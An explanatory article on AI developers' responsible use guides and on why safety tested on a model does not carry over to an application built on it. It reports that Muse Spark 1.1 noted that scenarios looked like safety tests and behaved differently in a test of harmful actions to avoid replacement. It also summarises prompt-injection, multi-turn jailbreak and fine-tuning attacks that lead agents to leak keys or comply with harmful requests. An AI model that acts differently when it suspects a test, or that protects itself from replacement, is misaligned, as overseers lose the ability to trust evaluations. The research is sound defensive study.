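# Responsible use guides for generative AI: what developers are asked to test before deployment

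## Responsible use guides and what they ask for

A responsible use guide is a document in which a company that trains a generative AI model advises other developers on building safe products with it. Generative AI models produce text, images or code on request. Most businesses that offer products based on these models download a model or pay for access to one rather than train their own, then add whatever their product needs. The advice covers choosing a use for the model, writing rules about what the product may produce, adding filters and informing users. The most basic request is to test the finished product in its own setting before releasing it, because the company that trained the model ran its safety tests without knowing what anyone would build.

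Meta, Google, OpenAI, Apple and IBM all publish guidance for developers, under different titles. Meta issued its *Responsible Use Guide* with the Llama 2 language model in July 2023 and has since revised and renamed it.

### The parties and the parts of an application

A model provider is an organisation that trains a model and releases it or sells access to it. An application developer is a person or organisation that builds a product on someone else's model. One company can be both. Meta provides the Llama models to outsiders and also runs AI features on its own platforms, where it said in 2023 that it adds safety measures for "context-specific risks".

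Some providers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone can then run the model on their own machines, where the provider cannot see how it is used. Other providers keep the weights and sell access through an API, which lets a developer's software send requests to the model and receive its outputs. They can cut off a customer's access, whereas providers that have published the weights mostly have to rely on documents to influence how developers use the model.

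Suppose a pharmacy chain wants an assistant on its website to answer customers' questions. The model is only one part of what the chain has to build:

- Its developers write a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before each customer's message: answer questions about our shops and products, send questions about doses to a pharmacist.
- They connect the chain's product pages and medicine leaflets through retrieval, which means fetching documents and placing them in the model's input so that it can answer from them.
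- They may add tools, say one that checks stock and one that orders a repeat prescription. The assistant is then an agent, an application in which the model takes actions through tools as well as writing text.
- They put safeguards around the model, such as a filter on what customers type, a filter on what the model writes, or a limit on the tools it can call.

Model-level safety is how safely the model behaves when someone tests it alone. System-level safety is how safely the whole application, including the chat window the customer sees, behaves with its real users, data and tools. A model that handles general health questions carefully may still quote the leaflet for the wrong strength of a drug when it is part of a pharmacy's assistant.

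### Guides, model cards, use policies and licences

A developer who adopts a model is given several documents at once, only some of which are binding. For Llama 2, for example, Meta put the licence, use policy and model card on a single download page and linked to the responsible use guide from there.

Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* is a contract that takes effect when a developer clicks a button or uses the model, and Meta may end it if the developer breaks its terms. Most of it concerns rights, including the right to use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge, though a company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for a separate licence. Meta supplies the model without warranties and makes the developer "solely responsible" for deciding whether using it is appropriate.

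An acceptable use policy lists what nobody may do with the model. Meta's covers violence, fraud, malware and the unlicensed practice of a profession, including medicine, which may apply to the pharmacy chain. Such a policy is legally binding only through a contract. Llama 2's licence incorporates the policy by reference, so a developer who breaks the policy also breaks the licence. Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models, also uses a contract. Its *Commercial Terms* allow customers to use the services only in compliance with its Usage Policy.

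According to Google's *Explore a model card*, a model card usually covers a model's inputs and outputs, training data, intended uses and limitations. Meta's card for Llama 2 follows this pattern, with benchmark scores and an estimate of the carbon emissions from training. Near the end, Meta says that it tested the model only in English and could not have covered every scenario, so developers should perform "safety testing and tuning tailored to their specific applications of the ..." before deploying any application. The research paper, *Llama 2* (2023), contains nearly the same recommendation.

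The card's next line links to the Responsible Use Guide for practical advice. Neither the licence nor the use policy mentions the guide or requires a safety test, so developers were asked to test only in the card and the guide, which are not binding. The closest rule in the policy bans failing to tell users about "known dangers" of an AI system, but a developer who has run no tests will know of few dangers to disclose.

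### Meta's guide, 2023 to 2025

The 22-page July 2023 guide divides product development into four stages: determining the use case, fine-tuning, addressing input and output risks, and building in transparency and reporting. At the use-case stage, the developer decides what the product is for and assesses how it could affect users and other people, for instance by interviewing likely users.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as the pharmacy's past conversations with customers. Meta divides it into steps, and most of the testing advice is in those steps. Developers first write a content policy, which sets out what the application may and may not produce. They then prepare data, train the model, and evaluate its task performance and safety.

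Safety benchmarking means running a fixed set of test inputs and measuring the violation rate, which is the share of inputs whose outputs break the content policy. Meta lists automatic classifiers, human raters and language models as ways to grade the outputs. A language model used this way is called a judge model. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the application misbehave. Meta wants red teams to have varied professional backgrounds and wants subject experts to label the responses. For the assistant, those experts would be pharmacists. Meta also suggests that a company that fine-tunes a model on personal data consider using privacy attacks to check whether the model has memorised any of it.

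The stage on input and output risks is about safeguards. Developers can filter users' prompts, block outputs that contain listed phrases, or train classifiers that respond to meaning. Meta warns that phrase lists misfire, since a word that looks sexually suggestive may be an ordinary medical term. A pharmacy would run into that on its first day. Meta also tells developers to expect imperfect protection even after rigorous design and testing. The advice on checking safeguards is short:

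- After any change to the prompts, test the product's performance from end to end.
- Use public collections of test prompts to measure whether the safeguards work.
- Cover every language that people use in the region where the product is available.

The guide mentions only briefly prompt injection, which is text from a user or a document that makes the model follow instructions the developer did not intend. In 2023 Meta described it mainly as a way to get around content restrictions.

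The last stage continues after release. Developers tell users they are dealing with an AI system and give them a way to report bad outputs. They track how often reports come in and read the reports along with a sample of other outputs.

Meta lets the developer decide what result is good enough. The developer is to keep "iterating until satisfied" with the model's performance on data held back from training. The guide contains no pass mark, set before testing, that the application must reach to launch.

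Meta released another edition in August 2023 and made larger changes the next year. The April edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024), issued with Llama 3, renamed the two middle stages "model-level alignment" and "system-level alignment". The model level covers data preparation and training, and the system level covers the protections that depend most on a product's users and setting. The guide also moved the content policy from the fine-tuning steps to the use-case stage. Many developers use a chat model without fine-tuning it, so they had little reason to reach the page on content policies in the 2023 layout. The main evaluation step stayed under model-level alignment.

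The April edition also adds a passage on overly strict protections. These can cause false refusals, in which the application declines or blocks a harmless request. Meta gives the example of a policy against helping scammers. A model under that policy may refuse to explain how a Ponzi scheme works, and as it gets better at stopping scams, it becomes more likely to refuse someone who asks how to protect themselves from identity theft. Meta thinks this trade-off is "probably impossible" to avoid and leaves the balance to each developer.

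The July edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) added a chapter on capabilities because Llama 3.1 could call tools and officially supported eight languages. A model asked about tomorrow's weather, for example, sends a query to a weather service. The result enters the model's input and may be offensive or carry an attack. Meta uses firmer wording here, saying developers "are expected to deploy system safeguards relevant to the tools they integrate". Because a model can write fluently in a language for which nobody has checked its safety, Meta also asks for "extensive testing" of whether cultural references and values come across properly. For products that write code, it asks for code-specific benchmarks and studies of whether the model will produce malware on request or introduce vulnerabilities by accident.

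The September edition of Meta's *Responsible Use Guide* (2024) covered Llama 3.2 and added a part on image reasoning. It also cautioned that the release's two smallest models would not suit every use.

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and renamed the guide the *Developer Use Guide*. Its landing page announces new material on agents and model reasoning. Meta's *Llama Protections*, a page about the company's filters, gives the fuller title "Developer Use Guide: AI Protections". The model card, Meta's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E* (2025), repeats the 2023 sentence on testing almost word for word. It adds that large language models "are not designed to be deployed in isolation" and recommends that developers build a dedicated evaluation dataset for their own use case.

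Meta's advice on that last point is inconsistent. In *Developer use guide resources*, the companion page to the guide, Meta says developers could build private benchmarks, but it prefers standard tests across the industry and recommends public benchmarks in the meantime. Public benchmarks let people compare models, but they contain no questions about the pharmacy's leaflets or its prescription system. A developer can do both kinds of test, and probably should, but one with time for only one kind would find different advice in the card and the companion page. The companion page is more useful on where to start a content policy. It reproduces 13 categories of harm from MLCommons, an industry consortium, including "specialized advice", the category a pharmacy would worry about most.

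### What Meta tells developers who use Muse

Meta's newer models are called Muse. Developers can use Muse Spark through an API and download a smaller Muse model, Muse Glimmer, which was released on 10 August 2026, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026).

Meta's guidance for Glimmer is in the model card itself, *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*. The card repeats the earlier advice that developers should do their own safety testing and tuning for their specific applications, and adds "and proposed languages". Meta again recommends a dedicated evaluation dataset. Because it built this model for agents, it also suggests that a person should confirm any irreversible action. Meta's own results support this caution, since attacks succeeded 28.4% of the time on Siren AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents that use tools. Where people under 18 may use the product, Meta makes the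 deployer responsible for assessing and reducing the risks to them. The card sets no minimum result for any of this and does not mention the Developer Use Guide.

Meta's licence terms have changed more than its advice to developers. Glimmer is licensed under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no list of forbidden uses. *Meta's Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quotes Amanda Brock, who heads the industry body OpenUK, calling the new models "markedly different from Llama" in their licensing. Meta still refers Glimmer's users to a usage policy, but Apache 2.0, unlike Llama's licence, does not make compliance with it a condition.

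Less information is available for Muse Spark. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* documents the tests Meta ran before launching the model. It concerns Meta's own decision to release, so a developer would read it much like a long model card. Meta's developer site now leads with Muse but still lists the Developer Use Guide under "Safety", next to the Llama filters. The API documentation menu, shown on Meta's *Models* page, covers topics from tool calling to pricing but has no entry for safety-testing an application. This is only weak evidence that the documentation lacks such advice, since it could be on a page listed under another heading.

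Under the API's terms, the customer acknowledges that outputs may be "inaccurate or inappropriate for your intended use cases". *Outputs may be inaccurate or non-unique* reproduces this clause on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms and tracks changes to them. The site records a first version of 8 July 2026 and an update on 5 August. A customer who accepts the clause comes close to agreeing that it is responsible for checking whether the outputs are fit for its purpose.

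### Current guidance side by side

Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub is blunter than Meta. Its Spark tool builds web applications and can add a model to them. On the responsible-use page, GitHub warns that Spark does not test the prompts people create within their applications, "so you must ensure that your included capabilities act as intended". The table compares that page and Anthropic's terms with Meta's current documents.

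| Document | Date | Audience | Tests asked for | Minimum result | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, developer use guide resources | Undated | Developers building on Llama | Evaluation of the model, preferably on public benchmarks | None | No |
| Meta, Llama 4 model card | April 2025 | Developers building on Llama 4 | Safety testing for each application, with a dedicated dataset; additional testing for more than five input images | None | No, though the licence on the same page does |
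| Meta, Muse Glimmer model card | August 2026 | Developers running the open Muse model | Safety testing for each application and language, with a dedicated dataset; risk assessment where under-18s may use the product | None | No |
| GitHub, responsible use of Spark | Undated | People building applications with Spark | A check that the application's AI features act as intended | None alongside the instruction | No: product documentation, despite the "must" |
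| Anthropic, commercial terms | Undated | Business customers | None in the compliance clause, which requires obedience to the Usage Policy | Not applicable | Yes, by contract |

Llama 4's documents, like Llama 2's, advise developers to test but do not oblige them to. The request for testing is in the model card, which is not binding. The licence on the same page is binding but contains no duty to test.

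### What the guides are for

Meta says its 2023 guide exists "to support the developer community by providing resources and best practices". Much of the guide reads like a manual, with practical detail that a disclaimer would not need. It explains how to split a dataset and how to collect rankings from human raters, and the later companion page gives tips on writing instructions for the people who label data.

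The guides also divide responsibility, and Meta does this openly. In every edition from July 2023 to September 2024, developers "are responsible for assessing risks" that come with their use case. Their responsibilities have grown with the models. In July 2024 Meta added the integration of tools and the use of unsupported languages. The Llama 4 card added images beyond the five that Meta had tested, and the Glimmer card added users under 18. Some of this accurately reflects who can do the testing, because Meta cannot test a tool it has never seen. The licence already limits Meta's legal exposure by disclaiming warranties and excluding liability for lost profits and indirect damages. A non-binding guide adds little to that protection, and the idea that Meta wrote the guides for this purpose is an inference.

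No edition lists protecting the provider's reputation as a purpose, but the way Meta has used the guide is evidence of it. Meta's *AI Safety Policies for Safety Summit*, a statement for the British government's 2023 AI Safety Summit, cites the launch of Llama 2, including the guide, among the things that "highlight our thoughtful and careful approach to AI development". New America's *Responsible Use*, an analysis by the think tank, makes a similar connection in its subtitle, which presents the guide as Meta's response to "one of the central fears of open source AI".

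The guide's opening pages fit that reading. The July 2023 and April 2024 editions begin with a section called "Open Innovation", where Meta argues that releasing models openly benefits society and makes the models safer. That argument doesn't help a developer ship a product, but it might interest a legislator. By July 2024, an overview of the new model had replaced the section. This doesn't prove why Meta wrote the guide, because a company addressing governments will cite whatever makes it look careful, and a document can be both good publicity and good advice.

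## Why testing the model does not test the application

A model that passed its provider's tests after training can still be unsafe in a particular product, so developers have reason to test their own applications, as Meta asks. The model's behaviour changes when a developer retrains it, gives it documents or connects it to tools, and even the same reply can be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

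### Whether safety belongs to the model

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against treating safety as something a model has or lacks, since most safety questions have no answer until someone specifies where and how the model will be used.

Phishing is an example of harm that depends on something outside the model. A phishing email might remind someone of a project deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The text could appear in any work email. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model has no access to. A provider could therefore only stop its model from writing phishing emails by stopping it from writing emails at all. The same problem arises with disinformation, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading framing afterwards.

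The pharmacy has this problem even with an ordinary question, such as how many paracetamol tablets are dangerous. The person asking may be a nurse, a parent whose child has got into the medicine cupboard, or someone planning an overdose, and all three may use exactly the same words. A precise answer is appropriate in a tool that only the chain's pharmacists can log in to, but it may be wrong for the public website. The model has no information about which of the two it is being used in unless the developers provide it.

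Despite its broad title, the essay is mainly about misuse, and even there it allows exceptions, such as child sexual abuse imagery, which is harmful however it is used. Narayanan and Kapoor think the argument applies less strongly to accidents, bias and prompt injection. They put over-reliance on flawed medical or legal advice outside their scope and say that studying models makes sense for those harms. A customer who trusts a wrong dose is not misusing anything, so the essay alone does not show that the pharmacy needs its own tests. The experiments described below are better evidence for that.

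Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some protections work best in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning and red-teaming models is useful, and the dispute is mostly about how much a provider can achieve that way. A provider can train a model to refuse requests that no product should fulfill, but it cannot check behavior that depends on the product, so that testing is left to the application developer.

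Building more of the safeguards into the model can also block legitimate uses. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes closed models whose guardrails kept them from helping people defend against a cyberattack. A defender and an attacker may need the same analysis of the same malicious code.

### Fine-tuning

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) measured how fine-tuning affects a model's refusals. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on several datasets, then gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored each reply for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate was the share of replies that scored 5.

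Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 100 harmful examples raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 91.8%, and ten examples, costing under $0.20, were enough to break its guardrails. Ordinary data also made the model less safe, which matters more to an honest developer. After one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions and answers, its harmfulness rate was 31.8%. Mixing 500 safety examples into the data lowered the rate to 19.7%, but the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning.

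Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights to make the example answers more likely, but it does not reward the model for keeping its refusals. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may forget them, or that training for helpfulness may conflict with them. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews evidence that safety training mostly affects the first words of a reply and a sparse set of the model's parameters, which would explain why small changes can undo it. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025) found that models lost more of their safety when the data from their original safety training resembled the later fine-tuning data. A provider can do little to prevent this resemblance, since it does not know what data its customers will use.

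Screening the training data for harmful material does not solve the problem either, because fine-tuning on harmless examples can also weaken a model's safety. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites experiments in which this happened after researchers selected harmless examples that the model processed similarly to harmful ones.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, tested how consistent the effect is. They fine-tuned a small Llama model and a small Mistral model on two harmless datasets, repeated each run five times with different random seeds, and tested the results on 440 unsafe requests. Harmfulness rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset, but the size of the increase depended partly on the seed. One Llama set-up complied with 73% of the requests in one run and 82% in another, although only the seed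 differed in training. Harmfulness rose much less when they fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, which suggests that unfamiliar content causes most of the increase. Developers fine-tune a model to teach it unfamiliar content, and the pharmacy's past conversations would contain a lot of it.

The medical results are the most relevant to a pharmacy, and they vary widely between models. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,100 risky medical questions in ten categories, including deliberate overdose, covert poisoning and drug interactions, and used GPT-5 to judge the answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of the questions. UltraMedical, a medical fine-tune of that model, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, and 47.5% of its answers contained concrete harmful guidance. Another medical fine-tune of the same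 model gave unsafe answers to only 4.8%.

*Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about UltraMedical. In its tests of models that control a care robot, UltraMedical's fine-tuning consistently improved safety, while three other families of medical models, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, became less safe. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026), a medical fine-tune of Qwen3-8B did worse than the original on every safety measure. Medical fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe, but a developer cannot tell from the base model's score, or even from someone else's test of the fine-tuned model, how the model will do on its own customers' questions.

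Ordinary quality checks can miss a loss of safety after fine-tuning. *SPQR* (2025) calls this loss "silent" because fine-tuned models often followed prompts as well as before, or better, while harmful behaviour returned. The provider ran its tests before the fine-tuning. *SafeTune* (2026), which describes a software library for detecting and repairing such damage, calls the developer who did the fine-tuning "the party best positioned to measure and repair" it.

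### Retrieved documents

Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, and developers usually add it to make answers more reliable. The pharmacy's leaflets should make the assistant less likely to invent doses. Developers might naturally expect an application that answers from trusted documents to be safer than the model alone.

*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) found that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from retrieved documents, can make its replies less safe. The study put 5,592 harmful questions to 11 models, first without documents and then with the five best-matching paragraphs from English Wikipedia and an instruction to answer only from those. Llama Guard 2, one of Meta's filter models, judged the replies. Eight of the 11 models gave sharply more unsafe replies with documents. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe replies rose from 0.3% to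 9.2%, and the number of risk categories in which it gave them rose from 7 to all 16.

Harmful documents explain only a small part of the rise. By the researchers' count, 94.7% of the sets of paragraphs were safe, and Llama-3-8B still gave unsafe replies 7.9% of the time when it received a safe set. They read a sample of these cases and saw two patterns:

- The model turned harmless information to a harmful use. It converted a passage about police tracking vehicles by GPS into advice on evading pursuit.
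- The model added material from its own training, although the instructions told it to use only the documents.

An and colleagues suspect that the task itself is the cause. Safety training mostly teaches a model to respond to questions asked on their own. Once a model has started summarising sources, it may no longer treat the question as one to refuse.

A good safety score can also mislead. Gemma-7B looked safe with retrieval, but it also refused 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, because it was bad at using documents rather than careful. Most of the adversarial prompts developed to defeat Llama-3-8B by itself failed when retrieval was on. A red team that attacks only the bare model can therefore miss some of the application's weaknesses and report others that don't affect it.

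A later experiment got different results on how much harm safe documents do. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested five open models on 346 harmful questions under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. All five models produced the most harm when the documents included the answer. When the documents were on the topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as harmful as with no documents, or less so. One was slightly above its very low starting rate, and only Qwen-2.5-7B was clearly more harmful. The models were safest with random documents, partly because they replied that the documents did not contain the information.

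The two sets of findings may differ less than they seem to. An and colleagues counted a document as unsafe only when two judge models both labelled it unsafe, and an encyclopaedia article can contain the answer to a harmful question without either model labelling it that way. Some of their "safe" documents might therefore have belonged in the answer-included group of the later experiment. The two teams also tested different models. They agree that a developer cannot tell how safe a model will be with documents from its score without them. Qwen-2.5-7B, for example, was the third safest of the five models without documents and the least safe when the documents contained the answer.

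The pharmacy's documents normally contain the answer. A medicine leaflet lists maximum doses, dangerous combinations and the signs of an overdose because patients need this information. The assistant could retrieve the same facts for someone who intends self-harm. In the later experiment, two of the five models gave noticeably more harmful answers about suicide and self-harm when the documents contained the information. But the pharmacy could not simply reuse that experiment's benchmark, because Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded medical advice as too dependent on context.

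### Tools

When a chat model writes something harmful, a person still has to read it and act on it. An agent's output can be a command that runs immediately, and its tools bring in text that other people may have written.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) has some of the most detailed recent figures on this. Meta published it in July 2026, and it distinguishes three configurations:

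- "Muse Spark 1.1" is normally the trained model without any safeguards around it.
- "Muse Spark 1.1 System" adds the safeguards that Meta runs on its API and in its own Meta AI product.
- "Muse Spark 1.1 Helpful" has had no refusal training, so that Meta can measure what the model is capable of when it does not refuse.

None of the three is a developer's application. Even the System configuration lacks the pharmacy's instructions, leaflets and ordering tool.

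The report allows a rough comparison between refusing in chat and refusing as an agent. Meta gave several models 80 chat requests for help with cyberattacks, and separately a set of multi-step attack tasks in which the models had tools such as a command line. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with none of the chat requests and 6.9% of the agent tasks, and Muse Spark 1.1 complied with none and 0.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 complied less often as an agent (8.6%) than in chat (12.5%), as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (6.9% and 11.2%). The two sets contain different requests, so tools are not the only possible explanation for the differences. The results suggest that how often a model complies in chat is a poor guide to how often it complies when it has tools, but they don't support a general rule that agents refuse less.

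The gap is much wider in Meta's two prompt-injection tests for coding agents. In both, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read while working, and tries to make the agent send out a secret key. The simpler test has 21 short, handmade coding tasks and gives the agent only a command line. The attack never obtained the key from Muse Spark 1.1, even with five attempts. The more realistic test uses 50 tasks from well-known Python projects and runs the model inside OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with its usual tools. In this test, the attack succeeded 24.2% of the time on the first attempt and 68.2% within five.

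GPT-5.5's first-attempt figure rose even more, from 0.8% in the simple test to 51.5% in the realistic one, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose only from zero to 1.5%. The tests differ in their tasks, their tools and where the attacker hides the text, so the gap has no single cause. Application developers have the same difficulty, because a real product also differs from a simple test in many ways at once. Hidden instructions in a supplier's product description on the pharmacy's website would reach a model that can order prescriptions.

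Meta similarly concludes from its results that the model's own resistance is "insufficient alone in agentic settings". It recommends that developers limit which tools the agent can call, isolate its workspace and restrict where it can send data. It also says the risk is much lower for an application without access to tools or files.

### Instructions, users and languages

The system prompt is often the only thing a small developer writes, and it alone can change how safe a model is. Qi and colleagues noticed in passing that the same model, before any fine-tuning, had different harmfulness scores depending on the system prompt they used.

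Meta treats the system prompt, which it calls the developer prompt, as a new route of attack in Muse Spark's API. It searched for developer prompts that would make a model comply with almost any request, and combined them with the 80 cyberattack requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro's compliance rose from zero to 31.6% and GPT-5.5's from 12.5% to 39.1%. Muse Spark 1.1 by itself reached 5.7%. No honest business would write such a prompt, but a pharmacy might tell its assistant to "never turn a customer away without an answer", and that line may push the model a little in the same direction. The pharmacy would have to test the assistant with that line in place to find out how much.

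Whether a model's response is appropriate depends partly on who is using it. Indira Saravanan and Fraser note that information suitable for a trained intelligence officer may be unsuitable for a member of the public or a schoolchild, and that developers must assess those uses separately. An and colleagues make a similar point about documents. Their risk categories treat unauthorised legal advice as a violation, but answering legal questions may be the purpose of an application built on a collection of statutes. A provider's test has to use one definition of harm, and that definition will be wrong for some products.

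Meta's figures for Muse Spark 1.1 are reassuring about the risk from untested languages. Meta tested 501 requests for malicious commands in English and seven other versions, including Hindi in both its own script and Roman letters. The model complied most often in English, at just under 2%. With Meta's safeguards, it refused 97.7% of requests about dangerous biology in English and 96.0% across a mix of other languages.

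These tests cover languages that are common on Meta's services and requests that a model should always refuse. The pharmacy is more worried about whether an answer in Polish gives the right interval between doses, which a refusal rate does not measure.

### Long conversations

Provider tests often consist of single questions, but customers ask follow-up questions, and each exchange becomes part of the input for the next. An attacker can use this to approach a forbidden subject in small steps. A model's behaviour can also change over a conversation without an attacker. Indira Saravanan and Fraser cite research in which models moved away from their usual assistant behaviour during harmless exchanges, such as a therapy conversation.

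Meta compared single-message attacks with attacks of up to ten turns. The table shows the attack success rate (the share of attacks that obtained the forbidden help) for Muse Spark 1.1 with and without Meta's safeguards.

| Test of cyberattack requests | Model alone, one message | Model alone, up to ten turns | With Meta's safeguards, one message | With Meta's safeguards, up to ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
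| Poly-Guard Bench | 2.8% | 11.2% | 1.2% | 6.9% |
| CyberBench | 3.0% | 9.0% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| RedCode | 8.0% | 12.0% | 7.0% | 12.0% |

On every test, attacks succeeded more often over multiple turns than in a single message. On Poly-Guard Bench, the model on its own failed four times as often over multiple turns, an increase that the single-message result gave no reason to expect.

Another of Meta's benchmarks, which involves no attacker, measures whether a coding agent notices a danger in its task, such as a reckless instruction, and warns the user before acting. Muse Spark 1.1 scored 90.7% on 107 tasks in which the user gave one instruction, and 35.3% on 23 tasks in which another model played a user who could reply. The other models also scored lower on the second group. That group is small, Meta is still developing it, and its tasks come from a different source, so the length of the conversation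 cannot account for the whole drop. Still, a developer whose customers can reply to the agent would be unwise to rely on the 90.7% score.

### How much a better model carries over

The choice of model still matters. In Meta's report, attack success on StrongREJECT v2, a test of attempts to get forbidden content, fell from 25.2% for Muse Spark 1.0 to 0.5% for version 1.1. On AgentDojo, the prompt-injection test, it fell from 11.9% to 0.7%. Meta ran these tests without system-level defences, so the improvement comes from the model, and any developer who switches to the new version probably gets some of it.

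Other experiments suggest that a model's safety partly carries over to the application. An and colleagues found that adding documents left the models' safety ranking mostly unchanged. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the safest in both conditions, and adding safe documents raised its rate of unsafe replies only from 0.3% to 0.7%. In the 2026 retrieval experiment, Phi-4 was the safest of the five models both with and without documents. A developer who starts with a safer model will usually get a safer application, though not always, as the Qwen-2.5-7B results show.

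Meta's StrongREJECT result of 0.5% means that the attacks obtained one of the 202 forbidden behaviours in the test. Meta's content policy determines what is forbidden. In a pharmacy's application, a model with a perfect score can still recommend a medicine that the pharmacy does not want it to recommend, or answer a dosing question that should have gone to a pharmacist.

AgentDojo is closer to some real products, since its tasks include unauthorised bank transfers and data theft. Meta sampled 949 combinations of a harmless task and an attack, so the 0.7% success rate for a single attempt corresponds to about seven successes. With five attempts, the rate rose to 2.5%, compared with 33.8% for the older model. In a separate injection test by the security company Gray Swan, the success rate against Muse Spark 1.1 was 0.3% for one attempt and 23.8% when the attacker could try 100 strategies. An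 attacker on a public website can keep trying, so the single-attempt figure is often the least relevant.

The AgentDojo score also did not predict the result of Meta's own coding-agent test. The same model resisted more than 99% of first attempts in AgentDojo but gave up the key in almost a quarter of first attempts in the coding-agent test. Both figures may be accurate for their own set-ups, but neither is an estimate for the pharmacy, whose tools and documents do not appear in the report.

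A newer model can be less safe on some subjects. GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to 0.2% of Li and colleagues' medical questions, and the later GPT-5.5 to 4.1%. Both were weakest on drug interactions, which a pharmacy's customers would often ask about. A developer who upgraded because of the general scores might have made the assistant worse.

Models may also behave differently in tests than in real use. Meta found that roughly 10% of Muse Spark 1.1's written reasoning on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks, raised the possibility that the scenario was a safety test or the request was not genuine. In a test of whether the model would take harmful actions to avoid being replaced, such comments appeared about 79% of the time, and the results differed significantly depending on whether they appeared. A test that looks like the real product should give fewer clues that it is a test, and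 the application's developer is best able to build one.

### When the application is safer than the model

An application can also be safer than the model it is built on. In Meta's table of attacks, its safeguards cut the success rate of CyberBench attacks on Muse Spark 1.1 from 9.0% to 4.6% in long conversations and from 3.0% to 0.8% for single messages. They did not change the success rate in long conversations on RedCode, so a developer cannot assume that safeguards that work against one kind of attack will work against another. The safeguards also made the model refuse more legitimate requests.

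Readers of Meta's report need to check which configuration a number describes. Its summary table lists 2.8% for cyberattack requests in chat and 6.9% for Poly-Guard Bench under the name "Muse Spark 1.1". The detailed results show that these figures are for the model with Meta's safeguards, and that the model alone scored 5.7% and 11.2%. The lower numbers may be more useful to API customers, since Meta applies those safeguards there. But a reader who attributed them to the model itself would overestimate how much protection remains if the safeguards fail.

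The strongest protections may not depend on a model's judgement. If the pharmacy's assistant can check stock but cannot place orders, no injected instruction can make it order a prescription. If the ordering tool accepts only repeat prescriptions that a doctor has already approved, the worst outcome is much less harmful, even with a model that attackers can easily fool. A test of the model alone would not show the effect of either restriction.

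## Deciding what to test and what counts as passing

Before running any tests, a developer has to decide which harms to look for and how many failures would be too many. In an invented example with invented figures, a pharmacy chain's assistant answers customers' questions in English and Spanish from the chain's help pages, which include the medicine leaflets. It can also look up a customer's orders and issue refunds. It handles 50,000 conversations a day, so a mistake that occurs in one conversation in 10,000 will happen about five times a day.

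### What the provider has already tested

The provider's published results are a sensible place to start. The developer needs to know which kinds of request the provider tested, in which languages, and with which safeguards on. Suppose the chain uses Claude Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, the main test of single harmful requests covers 16 policy areas in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The test does not include Spanish, which is easy to overlook because the results table gives one overall score for "all tested languages".

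A public benchmark may not fill the gap. MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security* lists only English, French and Chinese for the text version of AILuminate, the consortium's safety benchmark. The chain has no figures showing that the model refuses harmful requests as reliably in Spanish as in English, though it may well do so. Dosing instructions in Spanish need a separate test. "Once" is Spanish for eleven, so in a reply that mixes the two languages, "once a day" could be read as eleven times a day.

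Anthropic ran the test without the extra protections it applies in production, such as real-time monitoring. On the API with no system prompt, 94.67% of the model's replies were harmless. On claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, whose system prompt includes safety instructions, the figure was 99.53%. The chain will use the API with its own system prompt, so neither figure describes its assistant, and the higher one is probably less relevant. After its child safety tests, Anthropic encourages API developers to add safeguards to their system prompts.

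The details matter to a pharmacy too. The API score was almost two points below that of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's previous release, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. In one test, the model declined to give an injection dose but then described how to make the injection safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the replies it marked as failures discouraged drug use. A needle exchange might want that reply, but the pharmacy chain might not want it on its website, so the chain's developers have to decide whether it counts as passing.

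The chain can now list what remains untested:

- every subject in Spanish
- whether doses match the leaflets
- whether the assistant gives out other people's order records
- when it issues refunds

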